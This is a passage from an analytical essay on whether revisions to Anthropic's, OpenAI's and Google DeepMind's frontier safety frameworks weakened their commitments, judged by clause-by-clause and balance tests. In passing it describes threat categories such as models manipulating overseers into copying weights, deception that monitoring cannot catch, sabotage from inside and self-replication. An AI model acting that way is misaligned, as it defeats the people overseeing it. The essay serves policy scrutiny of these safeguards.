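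That may be right, but the changelog gives the conclusion without the analysis behind it. Under version 1.0, Anthropic would have examined a model that had triggered the test, confirmed that it posed no such risk, and then written a new test. Anthropic instead moved the threshold before any model had reached it. A company can reasonably correct a mistake early, but outsiders then have no examined model to check the correction against.

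The new threshold for AI research only partly fills the gap. It covers a danger that version 1.0 had mentioned only in its early guesses about ASL-4, and Anthropic expected the threshold to require a strong case that the model would not pursue goals of its own. However, a model that can replace a junior researcher has very probably been able to do two-to-eight-hour tasks for some time, so the safeguards would have applied earlier under version 1.0.

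### Reports and reviews

Most of what Anthropic added in version 2.0 concerns governance. The new version requires the company to write a Capability Report on why a model is far enough from a threshold, or a Safeguards Report on why its protections are adequate, and to publish summaries when it deploys the model. Anthropic also promised to consult outside experts, to notify the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 protection, and to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. Staff got an anonymous channel for reporting violations, which version 1.0 had promised only as part of reaching ASL-3, and Anthropic assured them that no contract would stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

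These duties give outsiders more to examine, within limits. The annual review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. Expert feedback mostly serves to improve later assessments, although the executives will "likely" seek it before high-stakes decisions. Version 2.0 also narrowed an older duty. The Responsible Scaling Officer used to report to the board and the trustees every quarter on implementation, noting any deficiencies, whereas Version 2.0 calls for updates to the board about cases of noncompliance.

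### Was it a step backwards?

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presented the rewrite as a "more flexible and nuanced approach" that kept the company's core promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, judged the rewrite a step backwards. It objected mainly that Anthropic had replaced precise definitions of thresholds and safeguards with qualitative descriptions, leaving the public to trust the company where they could previously have checked.

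The wording on safeguards supports this. In version 1.0, Anthropic called for keeping users' prompts to an ASL-3 model and its answers for at least 30 days, and expected world-class experts to spend many dozens of hours per topic attacking the model. Version 2.0 refers instead to "any necessary retention of logs", and Anthropic declined to specify the hours or the pass mark for those attacks. It argued that stating the desired outcome would let it adapt its methods as it learned. That is a fair engineering reason, but an outsider can check a 30-day minimum more easily than a requirement to keep logs as "necessary".

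The criticism of the thresholds is only half right. The autonomy threshold lost its numbers, but the weapons threshold never had any. For weapons, version 1.0 referred to a substantial increase in the risk of misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. Version 2.0 more specifically describes the people the model might help as having basic scientific training, funding and up to a year, and compares what they could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023.

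Precise thresholds can also be misleading. In *Responsible Scaling*, the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) found the 50% autonomy boundary hard to relate to any level of risk to society. Anthropic itself had called the five tasks placeholders that would almost certainly change.

A commenter under the LessWrong post made a sharper accusation, that the trigger now depended on the personal judgement of two executives. Another replied that version 1.0 hadn't fully specified its tests in advance either, and that the executives only approved or rejected a report already arguing that the model was below the threshold. The critic conceded both points but maintained that "at least 50% of the tasks" had been a more objective trigger than an internal process the public can't see. That narrower complaint is correct, and it persisted after these versions. The Future of Life Institute's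 *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies, still recommended that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

### Running the same model through both versions

Matching clauses works poorly when a developer has redrawn the thresholds, because a clause may have no single successor. It is easier to invent a model and ask what each version would require the developer to do with it:

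1. Describe the model by what it can do, without using either version's terms.
2. State which safeguards the developer already has.
3. Apply each version's triggers and list what follows for training, storage and release.
4. Compare the two lists, and repeat with other models.

The choice of models could bias the result, so the comparison should include one model for each threshold in either version, even if the other version has no counterpart, and at least one model whose test results are unclear. The following table does this for versions 1.0 and 2.0. In each case, Anthropic has not finished its ASL-3 safeguards, and the model has no dangerous abilities unrelated to the one described.

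| Hypothetical model | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives novices real help with a biological weapon | Training stops until containment is ready; no release until expert attacks fail | Equivalent temporary measures, or withdrawal and deletion; no training of equally capable models before the Security Standard | Mixed |
| Automates destructive cyberattacks | As above | Testing and documentation, no fixed safeguards | Weaker |
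| Passes 60% of the autonomy tasks | As above, unless Anthropic finds the test too cautious | Further testing and a progress update | Weaker |
| Does a junior AI researcher's whole job | As above, and possibly stricter rules not yet written | ASL-3 security or a temporary equivalent; no Deployment Standard | Mixed |
| Gives unclear results on weapons tests | Nothing, as no test has triggered | Anthropic treats it as past the threshold | Stronger |

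The method shows that the revisions required less of Anthropic for cyberattacks and early autonomy, known dangers that version 1.0 covered broadly, and more where the evidence is ambiguous. Ambiguous evidence may be common, because tests that can rule out an ability are hard to build. Counting the rows would be a mistake, since they are not equally likely or equally dangerous. The method also misses duties that don't depend on what a model can do, such as the annual review, so readers still need to compare those clause by clause.

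### Version 2.1: more thresholds, and one promise fewer

In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) added a second CBRN threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic expected this threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet described. Version 2.1 also split the AI research threshold in two. A model that could replace a junior researcher (AI R&D-4) required the ASL-3 Security Standard, while one that could dramatically accelerate AI progress (AI R&D-5) required at least ASL-4 security.

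For a model that speeds up AI progress, the split is a clear improvement, because the minimum rises from ASL-3 to ASL-4 security. For a model that only replaces a junior researcher, the result is mixed. Anthropic had previously "expected" such a model to need a written case about its goals, and the revision made this a requirement. But Anthropic had also expected such a model to need security against states, and it kept that expectation only for the higher threshold.

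The revision also ended a 2023 commitment. In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, so that rules for the next level would always exist before they were needed. By version 2.0, it had changed this to a promise to add the ASL-4 thresholds to the policy and to check a model against them before deploying it. In version 2.1, Anthropic decided "not to maintain" the original commitment because, it said, dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, and to describe the safeguards for any threshold before training or deploying a model that reaches it.

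Those replacements restore much of the old commitment, and the reason for the change is consistent with a policy that no longer divides thresholds into levels. A reader who relied on Anthropic's website would have learned of the new commitment but not that the old one had ended, which is mentioned only in the changelog attached to the policy.

### Version 2.2: insiders

The ASL-3 Security Standard protects model weights from groups such as criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. Since version 2.0, a footnote had made an exception for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff who work for a foreign government. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, widened the exception to cover insiders who are either sophisticated or state-compromised.

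The change is larger than it sounds because "sophisticated" refers to an insider's access rather than their skill. An insider is sophisticated if they have standing access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access to them. The standard therefore still covers a receptionist or a salesperson, but no longer covers an engineer with access who sells the weights to a criminal group with no state involvement. Attacks by states that deliberately target Anthropic, including through insiders, were already outside the standard, so the practical change concerns employees acting alone or for someone other than a state.

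Anthropic gave two reasons in the changelog. First, the danger at the CBRN-3 threshold, its new name for the original weapons threshold, comes from many people using an unguarded model. That is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards for everyone than through theft, so the few employees who could steal the weights add little risk. Second, the main worry at the AI R&D-4 threshold is a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't depend on theft.

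The point about AI research is persuasive, though it raises the question of why that threshold requires the Security Standard. The point about weapons is weaker because the number of employees who could steal the weights matters less than what happens after a theft. A single copy posted online would give large numbers of people the unguarded model. Anthropic would need to argue that such a leak is very unlikely, but the changelog only compares its likelihood with that of another route.

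This doesn't mean that Anthropic stopped guarding against insiders. In October 2024, it published plans to remove standing access to the weights and require several people to authorize each temporary grant. But it described those plans as non-binding, and even under them, the standard would no longer cover anyone who could request a temporary grant.

### Weakening a rule just before it applies

When version 2.2 took effect, all of Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2. The company activated its ASL-3 safeguards that month, as Kim reported in *Anthropic Unveils RSP Version 3 with Major AI Safety Overhaul* (2026). Claude Opus 4, the first model released under them, came out on 22 May, eight days after the footnote changed, so the exception for insiders with access was in place from the first day the standard applied to a released model.

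There is a good case for treating such a change more severely. A commitment about a distant danger requires almost nothing of the developer until the danger is near, and the public values it for what it will require then. If the developer can weaken the commitment at that point, the earlier promise gave little protection. A developer that amends a rule with a particular model in mind can also fit the rule to that model, and people who object have very little time to do so.

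Yet developers also learn most about a standard in the last weeks before it applies, when the engineers who have to implement it discover which parts are misdirected or impossible. A test that punished late corrections would encourage developers to weaken their commitments years ahead, when fewer people are paying attention, or to leave a bad rule in place and quietly break it. The timing also doesn't show whether a change was a good-faith correction or a convenient retreat, since either would come just before the standard applied.

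Whether a commitment became weaker should depend only on the old and new texts, but timing can affect how much the loss weighs in a balance test. A reader could weight each loss by the chance that the commitment will apply before the next revision, so a clause with a 90% chance would count nine times as much as an equally important one with a 10% chance. Late changes should also need a stronger justification to be excused. A developer could avoid most of the suspicion about timing by applying a weaker rule only to models whose training starts after it publishes the change.

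### The verdicts

Judged against the previous version, and before any excuses, the three revisions come out as follows.

| Revision | Line-by-line test | Balance test | Core test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Fails | Probably fails | Fails |
| 2.0 to 2.1 | Fails narrowly | Passes | Passes on most readings |
| 2.1 to 2.2 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Version 2.0 fails the core test because it has no threshold for cyberattacks and because reaching the old autonomy level no longer triggers safeguards. Zhu traced 73 commitments in version 1.0, coded 47 as weakened, removed or relocated and 10 as strengthened, and counted 22 new ones in version 2.0. If every change counts the same, the revision also fails the balance test, because losses outnumber gains by 47 to 32. It passes only if the average gain is worth at least about one and a half times the average loss. Someone who cares most about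 outside scrutiny, or about how a developer must act under uncertainty, could reasonably weight the changes that way.

Zhu did not code the two smaller revisions, but they are short enough to read in full. Version 2.1 fails the line-by-line test because, among other things, Anthropic no longer had to update its list of thresholds when a model reached the autonomy checkpoint. The new thresholds in version 2.1 easily outweigh that loss. Whether it passes the core test depends on whether the expectation of stronger security for AI R&D-4, which the revision dropped, was a commitment or a forecast. The wording "we expect" reads more like a forecast.

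Version 2.2 changed the least and has the most certain result. It removed something and added only a definition, so it fails the balance test under any positive weighting. It also fails the core test, because securing model weights is part of what Anthropic must do when a model crosses a threshold.

Version 2.1 also fails the core test if the baseline is the strongest earlier form of each commitment, because it restored neither the autonomy threshold nor the coverage of cyberattacks.

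## A dropped risk category: OpenAI and persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion as a risk category from its Preparedness Framework. It announced the removal in the changelog and said it would address the risk by other means. Whether the revision passes a non-regression test therefore depends partly on whether those means address the risk as well as the framework did.

### Persuasion in the Beta

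The Beta of December 2023 tracked four risk categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion, and model autonomy. Model autonomy covered a model's ability to act, gather resources and copy itself without human direction. OpenAI described the four as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It also promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", dangers outside these four categories.

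OpenAI used "persuasion" to mean getting people to change their beliefs or act on them. Strongly persuasive material is rare because it takes people so much work, and OpenAI was concerned that a model could produce anything up to its own level of skill almost for free.

| Level | The model is as persuasive as | Why it matters, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
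| Medium | Typical human writing, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source | Works like a large, cheap, moderately skilled workforce for campaigns and scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Nothing human: it can get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Could control nation-states and extract secrets |

The Beta's sample tests show that the persuasion category covered both people using a model to sway the public and a model manipulating the people in charge of it. Some tests measured whether a model's articles shifted political opinions more than human writing did, or whether the model could talk people into giving to charity. Others measured whether it could trick employees into handing over passwords, or persuade OpenAI's staff to copy a model's weights to a new location.

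OpenAI also worked through what it would do if a new model scored High. It would withhold the model until safeguards brought the score down to Medium, and protect the weights from likely thieves, such as foreign disinformation groups. If OpenAI could find a qualified outside auditor, that auditor would check the result.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), a close reading of version 2, notes that OpenAI rated its o1 model Medium for persuasion, one level below High, and deployed it, as the Beta allowed. The rating doesn't show that o1 was close to High, because Medium meant being about as persuasive as an op-ed, while High meant being as persuasive as someone who can change a whole country. But in a tweet that the technology site The Decoder quoted in its report on the Beta, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would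 be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence.

### Where the categories went

Version 2 has three tracked categories and a new list of research categories, which are risks that OpenAI studies but does not yet consider ready to track.

| Beta category | Tracked in version 2 | On the research list |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | |
| CBRN | Biological and chemical | Nuclear and radiological |
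| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement | Long-range autonomy; autonomous replication and adaptation |
| Persuasion | | Some deception and social engineering, under other names |

Risks on the research list have no High or Critical thresholds. OpenAI commits to developing tests for them and publishing summaries where feasible, and it lists a "potential response" to each. If a model can survive and copy itself in the wild, the potential response is to make replication a tracked category. Under the Beta, a model with that ability was rated Critical, and OpenAI had to stop developing it until the company had reduced the risk.

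Persuasion is on neither list as its own category. OpenAI now mentions deception under "Undermining Safeguards" and social engineering under "Long-range Autonomy", which are both research categories. So the company still promises to study models that manipulate their overseers, but it dropped the part of the persuasion category that covered swaying the public.

OpenAI also abolished the Low and Medium levels, which it said had played no operational part in its work, though the old rules allowed deployment only of models that scored Medium or lower. Outsiders also used the levels. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the revision, Zvi Mowshowitz regretted losing a scale on which he could place each model and ask how dangerous the middle range was.

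### The case for removing it

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, presented the new list as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. A risk must now meet five criteria to be tracked. OpenAI said that persuasion does not meet them, but did not say which ones it fails.

| Criterion | What it requires | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from the ability to severe harm | Probably; the Beta described one |
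| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Doubtful above Medium |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Arguable |
| Net new | Impossible with the tools of 2021 at that scale or cost | Probably, because of the cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or can't feasibly undo | Disputed |

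Severity alone can't explain the change. OpenAI had tracked persuasion under the Beta's definition of a catastrophe, which was almost the same but used "many individuals" in place of thousands.

A better reason for dropping persuasion is that it is hard to measure. An experimenter can compare a model's article with an op-ed, but it is hard to imagine a test before release that would show a model to be as influential as a national political figure. An anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI made a similar point to Goldman and Kahn (2025) for their *Fortune* report, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. The researcher thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through the terms of service, because persuasion is difficult to evaluate in advance and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. Goldman and Kahn add that persuasive ability isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, researchers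 at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

The difficulty of measuring persuasion would not by itself justify leaving it off both lists. OpenAI created the research list partly for risks that need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, and it put nuclear weapons there because it can't fully study them without classified information. Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold to its framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion.

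In place of the tracked category, OpenAI pointed to several existing measures. Its Model Spec, the public rules for how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. The company restricts using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates influence operations that use them. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards and laws that let people trace where content came from.

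### The old Critical definition

Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion. He objects that OpenAI's argument fits the lower levels of its old scale but not the top one. He argues that no social measure could cope with a model that can convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, even if people knew about it and prepared in advance. He thinks the same is true of models at the High level.

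He also suspects that persuasion failed the last of the five criteria, but disputes that its harms are remediable. People can undo a harm only if they recognise it and want to undo it, and a sufficiently persuasive model could convince them that nothing was wrong. It could also convince its testers that it was not very persuasive.

This argument is strong for Critical models but weaker for High ones, since countries have had very influential leaders and campaigners before, and their opponents have often managed to organise against them. But OpenAI removed the whole category, so its justification has to cover the Critical level too. If no Critical model is close to being built, keeping the definition would have burdened the company very little.

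Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion may be far more dangerous for children, or for people in authoritarian states, than OpenAI judged it to be in general. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern of companies giving risks lower priority just as AI systems come close to posing them.

### Whether usage rules can replace a test

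Under the Beta, OpenAI had to test how persuasive a model was before releasing it, and could not release it if it was still rated High with safeguards in place. A usage rule restricts what customers may do with a model that is already available, but does not require OpenAI to test the model or withhold it.

Whether usage rules work better than a test depends largely on how persuasive the model is. They may well work better for a model that writes as well as a typical columnist. Testing it would only confirm that it writes decent prose, which is already known. An influence operation using such a model would also need fake accounts, an audience and a steady supply of posts, which investigators can look for but a laboratory test can't detect.

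If a model were much more persuasive, OpenAI would discover this after release, from the model's effects on people. The rules also wouldn't stop thieves who had copied the weights, because they wouldn't need an account that OpenAI could close. A ban on political campaigning leaves out some of what the Critical definition covered, such as persuading an official to reveal secrets.

Monitoring was not new either, because OpenAI had already promised in the Beta to monitor misuse. One of its sample measures was the share of users who employed a model for political persuasion. OpenAI had both monitoring and testing in 2023 and kept only the monitoring in 2025. The usage rules are worth having but are not an equivalent replacement for a test and a bar on release.

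OpenAI's designation of Astra as Critical in cybersecurity required stronger safeguards. A model with equally extreme persuasion capabilities would have crossed no threshold, because the framework no longer tracks persuasion. OpenAI could still restore a persuasion threshold in its planned rewrite of the framework.

### Manipulation returns in 2026

Thirteen months after the removal, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the companion document for regulators. It covers four risks, including "harmful manipulation", meaning the strategic distortion of human behaviour, for example through election interference or influence operations.

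OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing capability for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. The section on risk tiers also has an entry for manipulation, but that entry has no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says the risk may be best addressed through measures such as monitoring after deployment, rather than by evaluating models beforehand.

| | Beta, 2023 | Version 2, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
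|---|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | Changing people's beliefs or actions, including deception | Not covered, apart from some deception and social engineering under research | Distorting human behaviour, including election interference |
| Threshold | High and Critical | None | None |
| Test before release | Yes | No | No specific commitment |
| Consequence | No release above Medium, no further development above High | Usage rules and monitoring | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable |

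The consequence in the last column applies to every risk in the document, which makes it look strong, but to use it OpenAI has to decide how much manipulation risk a model poses. The company says it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, and that its method for manipulation is still at an early stage. Until it has a method, the promise barely specifies what would trigger the consequence for manipulation.

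Deception has fared better than persuasion. OpenAI included it in the tiers for loss of control, which rise from a model that deceives in narrow, heavily prompted situations to one that monitoring cannot reliably catch. Most of those tiers are also exploratory, but they describe levels a tester could look for.

### When coverage elsewhere should count

A test that looked only at the Preparedness Framework would ignore the 2026 document altogether. That would be too strict, since OpenAI states that the two documents together describe its practices. But a test that accepted any mention of the risk anywhere would be too easy to satisfy. Coverage elsewhere should count as an equivalent replacement if it meets three conditions:

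1. It is in force by the time the original commitment ends.
2. It binds the developer at least as firmly.
3. It is at least as strong in scope, threshold and consequence, and in the other dimensions of the comparison.

The 2026 document came thirteen months too late to meet the first condition. Zhu left it out of the comparison of the Beta with version 2 for the same reason. A later repair can't change what the April 2025 revision did, although it can reduce the loss that remains today.

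The document does better on the second condition. OpenAI designated it as the company's official framework under California's law, which gives it a legal status that the Preparedness Framework lacks. But OpenAI says it will update the document as its regulatory requirements change, so the document could stop covering manipulation if regulators stopped asking for it. OpenAI gave no similar indication that the Beta's categories depended on the law.

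The third condition is decisive because the new document restores most of the scope but not the thresholds or the test. Bringing back manipulation therefore improves on version 2 but does not make up for the removal.

### Which models OpenAI may deploy

The deployment rule attracted almost as much attention as persuasion. According to Goldman and Kahn, OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a medium risk, and would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate precautions. The change is smaller than it sounds because the Beta's limit applied to the score after safeguards. OpenAI could always have released a highly capable model if its safeguards were good enough. Mowshowitz calls the new rule a large retreat in OpenAI's commitments, but concedes that it is not a functional change.

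Version 2 changed how OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Under the Beta, OpenAI would repeat its capability tests on the safeguarded model and look for a score of Medium or below. It now calls this approach "flawed", with some justification, because repeating the tests can't measure safeguards that work outside the model, such as checking customers' identities or banning abusive accounts. Version 2 requires a Safeguards Report that assesses each protection separately, which is a better method, but it removes the fixed limit. OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group, decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and may consider how much risk rivals' models already create.

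*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* points out that the chief executive can deploy dangerous models unilaterally. This is a serious weakness but not a regression, because the Beta also let Leadership decide without the advisory group.

The rule for the most dangerous models changed as well. OpenAI (2025) restated the Beta's limit on further development in a February update for the Paris summit, two months before replacing it. Version 2 halts development of Critical models only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, although it separately requires safeguards during development. The Beta also required dependable evidence that such a model would not start Critical-level tasks on its own initiative. Version 2 lets OpenAI choose among several arguments, so it can rely on close monitoring instead of evidence that the model is well aligned.

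### Testing and outside access

In the Beta, OpenAI promised to test versions of each model that it had fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular kind of misuse, and to repeat its tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Version 2 requires tests before each covered deployment, but it requires earlier tests only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk during development. It mentions fine-tuning a model for testing mainly for cases where the weights will be public.

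A footnote that the changelog does not mention also covers new models derived from old ones. If OpenAI fine-tunes, distils or compresses a model that was below High, the result will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe it has become significantly more capable. This makes sense for a compressed copy, which seldom gains abilities, but less so for a model trained further on, say, laboratory protocols, because finding out whether it has improved requires testing it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticised the loss of required tests for fine-tuned models, though he said he was happy overall to see an update.

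It also doesn't mention the change to outside access. The Beta committed OpenAI to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models for testing. Under version 2, OpenAI will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing and such testing is available and feasible. Zhu codes both changes as weakenings that OpenAI did not announce. OpenAI did disclose that it was giving less priority to safety drills, which the Beta had recommended holding at least once a year, and said it would concentrate on continuous attacks against its own safeguards.

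### What became stronger

The Beta said little about what adequate protection would look like, while Version 2 has a long appendix on it. Most of the safeguards against misuse there are only illustrations, but the security practices for High models are requirements. They include strict limits on access, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits. A model with High cyber capabilities also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. OpenAI now commits to publishing its test results and its reasons for major deployments, whereas the Beta promised only to show reports and decisions to the board and staff.

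Version 2 made the Critical threshold for cybersecurity easier to reach, and therefore more protective. In the Beta, one of the two ways to reach it was to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". Version 2 requires this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is close to how OpenAI described Astra's abilities when it rated the model Critical. Under the older wording, OpenAI could more easily have argued that Astra fell short.

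The biological and chemical thresholds became stricter in some ways and looser in others. Mowshowitz thinks they became stronger, and version 2 does fix the baseline for comparison at the tools of 2021, so the standard can't drift as ordinary AI models improve. But the Beta rated a model Critical if it let anyone create a known weapon. Version 2 drops that clause, so such a model might now count only as High. OpenAI also dropped a clause that rated a model High if it helped an expert develop a new kind of threat, and kept only the Critical version, which covers highly dangerous new threats.

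### How the revision fares

Zhu traced 41 commitments in the Beta and coded 30 as weakened, removed or relocated and 2 as strengthened. Zhu also counted 10 additions in version 2. The Beta is the only earlier version, so it is the only possible baseline. The verdicts below do not yet take into account whether OpenAI's reasons excuse any of the losses.

| Test | Version 2 alone | Counting the 2026 document as well |
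|---|---|---|
| Line-by-line | Fails | Fails |
| Balance | Probably fails | Uncertain |
| Core | Fails | Fails |

The balance test is the only close one. With equal weights, losses outnumber gains by 30 to 12, so the average gain would have to be worth two and a half times the average loss for the revision to pass. Someone who believes that biological weapons and cyberattacks account for nearly all of the danger could plausibly value the new security requirements that highly and care little about persuasion or annual drills. The 2026 document adds further gains, including a much lower threshold for severe harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But if the balance test doesn't let better protection against one danger offset worse protection against another, the revision fails because of persuasion alone.

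The result of the core test is harder to dispute, because OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and removed its thresholds and consequences in the same revision. Even a reader who prefers the new deployment rule and considers the changes to the biological thresholds harmless would have to count that as a loss. The 2026 document names the risk again, but does not restore the level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must act.

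## Vaguer wording and wider coverage: Google DeepMind's updates

Google DeepMind has revised its Frontier Safety Framework three times. It added risks, including manipulation, which OpenAI had stopped tracking, but it also replaced figures and names with general descriptions. Judging these revisions requires deciding whether a vaguer commitment is also a weaker one.

Google DeepMind (2024) described the first version as exploratory and expected it to "evolve significantly". All four versions have seven thresholds, but the list has changed a good deal.

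| Risk | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (Feb 2025) | 3.0 (Sep 2025) | 3.1 (Apr 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Two, biological only | One, for all CBRN weapons | One | One, plus a lower "tracked" level |
| Cyberattacks | Two | Two | One | One |
| Acceleration of AI research | Two | Two | Two | Two |
| Autonomy | One | None | None | None |
| Manipulation | None | None | One, exploratory | One, exploratory |
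| Models undermining human control | None | Two, exploratory | Two, "illustrative only" | One, tracked |

### Version 2.0: a security level for every misuse threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) described five levels of security, from ordinary company controls to weights that people generally cannot access. It didn't match these levels to thresholds, which is the gap Karnofsky pointed out.

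Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) closed most of that gap. It now assigned each misuse threshold a security level from a scale developed by the research institute RAND, on which higher levels protect against more capable thieves. The weapons and cyber thresholds got level 2, the lower AI research threshold got level 3, and the threshold for fully automating AI research got level 4.

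Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) announced this as "stronger security protocols", which is fair, with two qualifications. The levels are recommendations to the whole industry, not promises by Google DeepMind alone. The company also adopted RAND's general principles without its concrete measures, and dropped its own measures from version 1.0, such as hardened workstations for staff with direct access to the weights.

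The rule for releasing models also improved. Version 1.0 had four illustrative levels of deployment safeguards, one of which involved a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk low enough. Version 2.0 requires a safety case for every model that reaches a misuse threshold, and a governance body must find it adequate before general release.

Zhu did not trace this revision, but a reading of both texts turns up at least four losses:

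- Version 1.0 had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. Version 2.0 has none.
- Version 1.0 had a threshold for helping experts develop new biological threats. The CBRN threshold in version 2.0 covers more kinds of weapon, but only help to a "low-resourced actor".
- Google DeepMind had aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. In version 2.0 it intends to test them "regularly".
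- The commitment to pause work or add protocols when safeguards weren't ready became a response that "may involve" a pause.

Google DeepMind explained only the removal of autonomy in any detail. According to a footnote, the new section on models undermining human control covers most of the advanced risk, and level 2 security would be adequate against misuse without extra deployment safeguards. Neither reason quite justifies the removal. The new section concerns models with enough stealth and situational awareness to get around oversight, but a model that rents servers and copies itself on a criminal's instructions needs no stealth. And if level 2 security is adequate for autonomy, Google DeepMind could have kept the threshold and recommended level 2, as it did for weapons and cyberattacks.

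### Version 3.0: what it gained and lost

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) is about twice as long as its predecessor. Zhu traced 33 commitments from version 2.0 and coded 17 as weakened, removed or relocated and 7 as strengthened. Zhu also counted 8 additions. The most important changes in either direction follow.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
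| Manipulation | No threshold | Exploratory threshold, level 2 security | Stronger |
| Releases that need an approved safety case | General public release | Any external release, and large-scale internal use of models past an AI research threshold | Stronger |
| Occasion for assessing risk | "Regularly" | Before the first external release of each new frontier model | Stronger |
| Lower AI research threshold | "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "from historical rates" | Weaker |
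| Cyber thresholds | Two, one of them with a figure | One, without a figure | Weaker |
| Safety case after release | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Weaker |
| Reviewing body | Three councils, named as examples | "appropriate governance function" | Weaker |
| Pausing work | A response "may involve" it | Not mentioned | Weaker |

Google DeepMind still cannot release a model that crosses a threshold until the governance function finds the safety case adequate, and further development still depends on security that the company considers sufficient. These restrictions make the change in the last row less alarming, but the framework no longer contains a sentence about stopping development that an outsider could cite.

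Google DeepMind's updates widened but also weakened its coverage of misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company stopped treating the acceleration of AI research purely as a form of misuse, and its safety cases for models past the thresholds for that risk must now consider whether the model itself might misbehave. But the section on models undermining human control became "illustrative only". It had listed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as the mitigation for the first of its two levels, and in version 3.0 this became "one possible mitigation".

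Stelling and colleagues compared the same two versions and reported lower scores on several criteria, including the definition of thresholds, monitoring after release, and internal challenge to decisions. Their table lists only losses, so it omits the wider release rule. Most of their quotations match the frameworks, but some of their readings are too harsh. For example, they say both of the old cyber thresholds had quantitative benchmarks, but only one had a figure, a reduction in attackers' costs "of an order of magnitude or more". They also treat the three councils as a fixed list, although version 2.0 introduced them with "such as". The clearer loss is Google DeepMind's promise, in a neighbouring sentence, that its AGI Safety Council would periodically review how the company carried out the framework. They also quote a phrase about competitors that does not appear in version 3.0, though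 the document does allow comparisons with other companies' models.

### What an outsider can conclude without a figure

The lower AI research threshold has had three forms.

| Version | What crosses the threshold | Example figure | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | A model that could significantly accelerate AI research at a leading lab | 3X | The pace of algorithmic progress |
| 2.0 | A model that can accelerate AI development or has done so | 2x | AI progress from 2020 to 2024 |
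| 3.0 and 3.1 | A model that has accelerated AI development | None | "Historical rates" |

The old 3X threshold measures the pace of algorithmic progress, while the new 2x threshold measures the pace of AI progress overall, so the lower figure is not necessarily stricter. AI progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If each contributes half, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress doubles the total (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2), and the two thresholds coincide. If algorithms contribute only a third, the same tripling raises the total by a factor of about 1.7, which meets the old threshold but not the new one.

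The change in version 3.0 is easier to judge. Suppose researchers agree on an index of AI progress that rose by 10 points a year from 2020 to 2024, 14 points in 2025 and 20 points in 2026, and that a model caused the acceleration. Under version 2.0, anyone can divide 20 by 10 and see that the model has crossed the threshold. Under version 3.0, the answer depends first on what "historical rates" means.

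| Reading of "historical rates" | Points per year | Acceleration in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2024 | 10 | 2.0 times |
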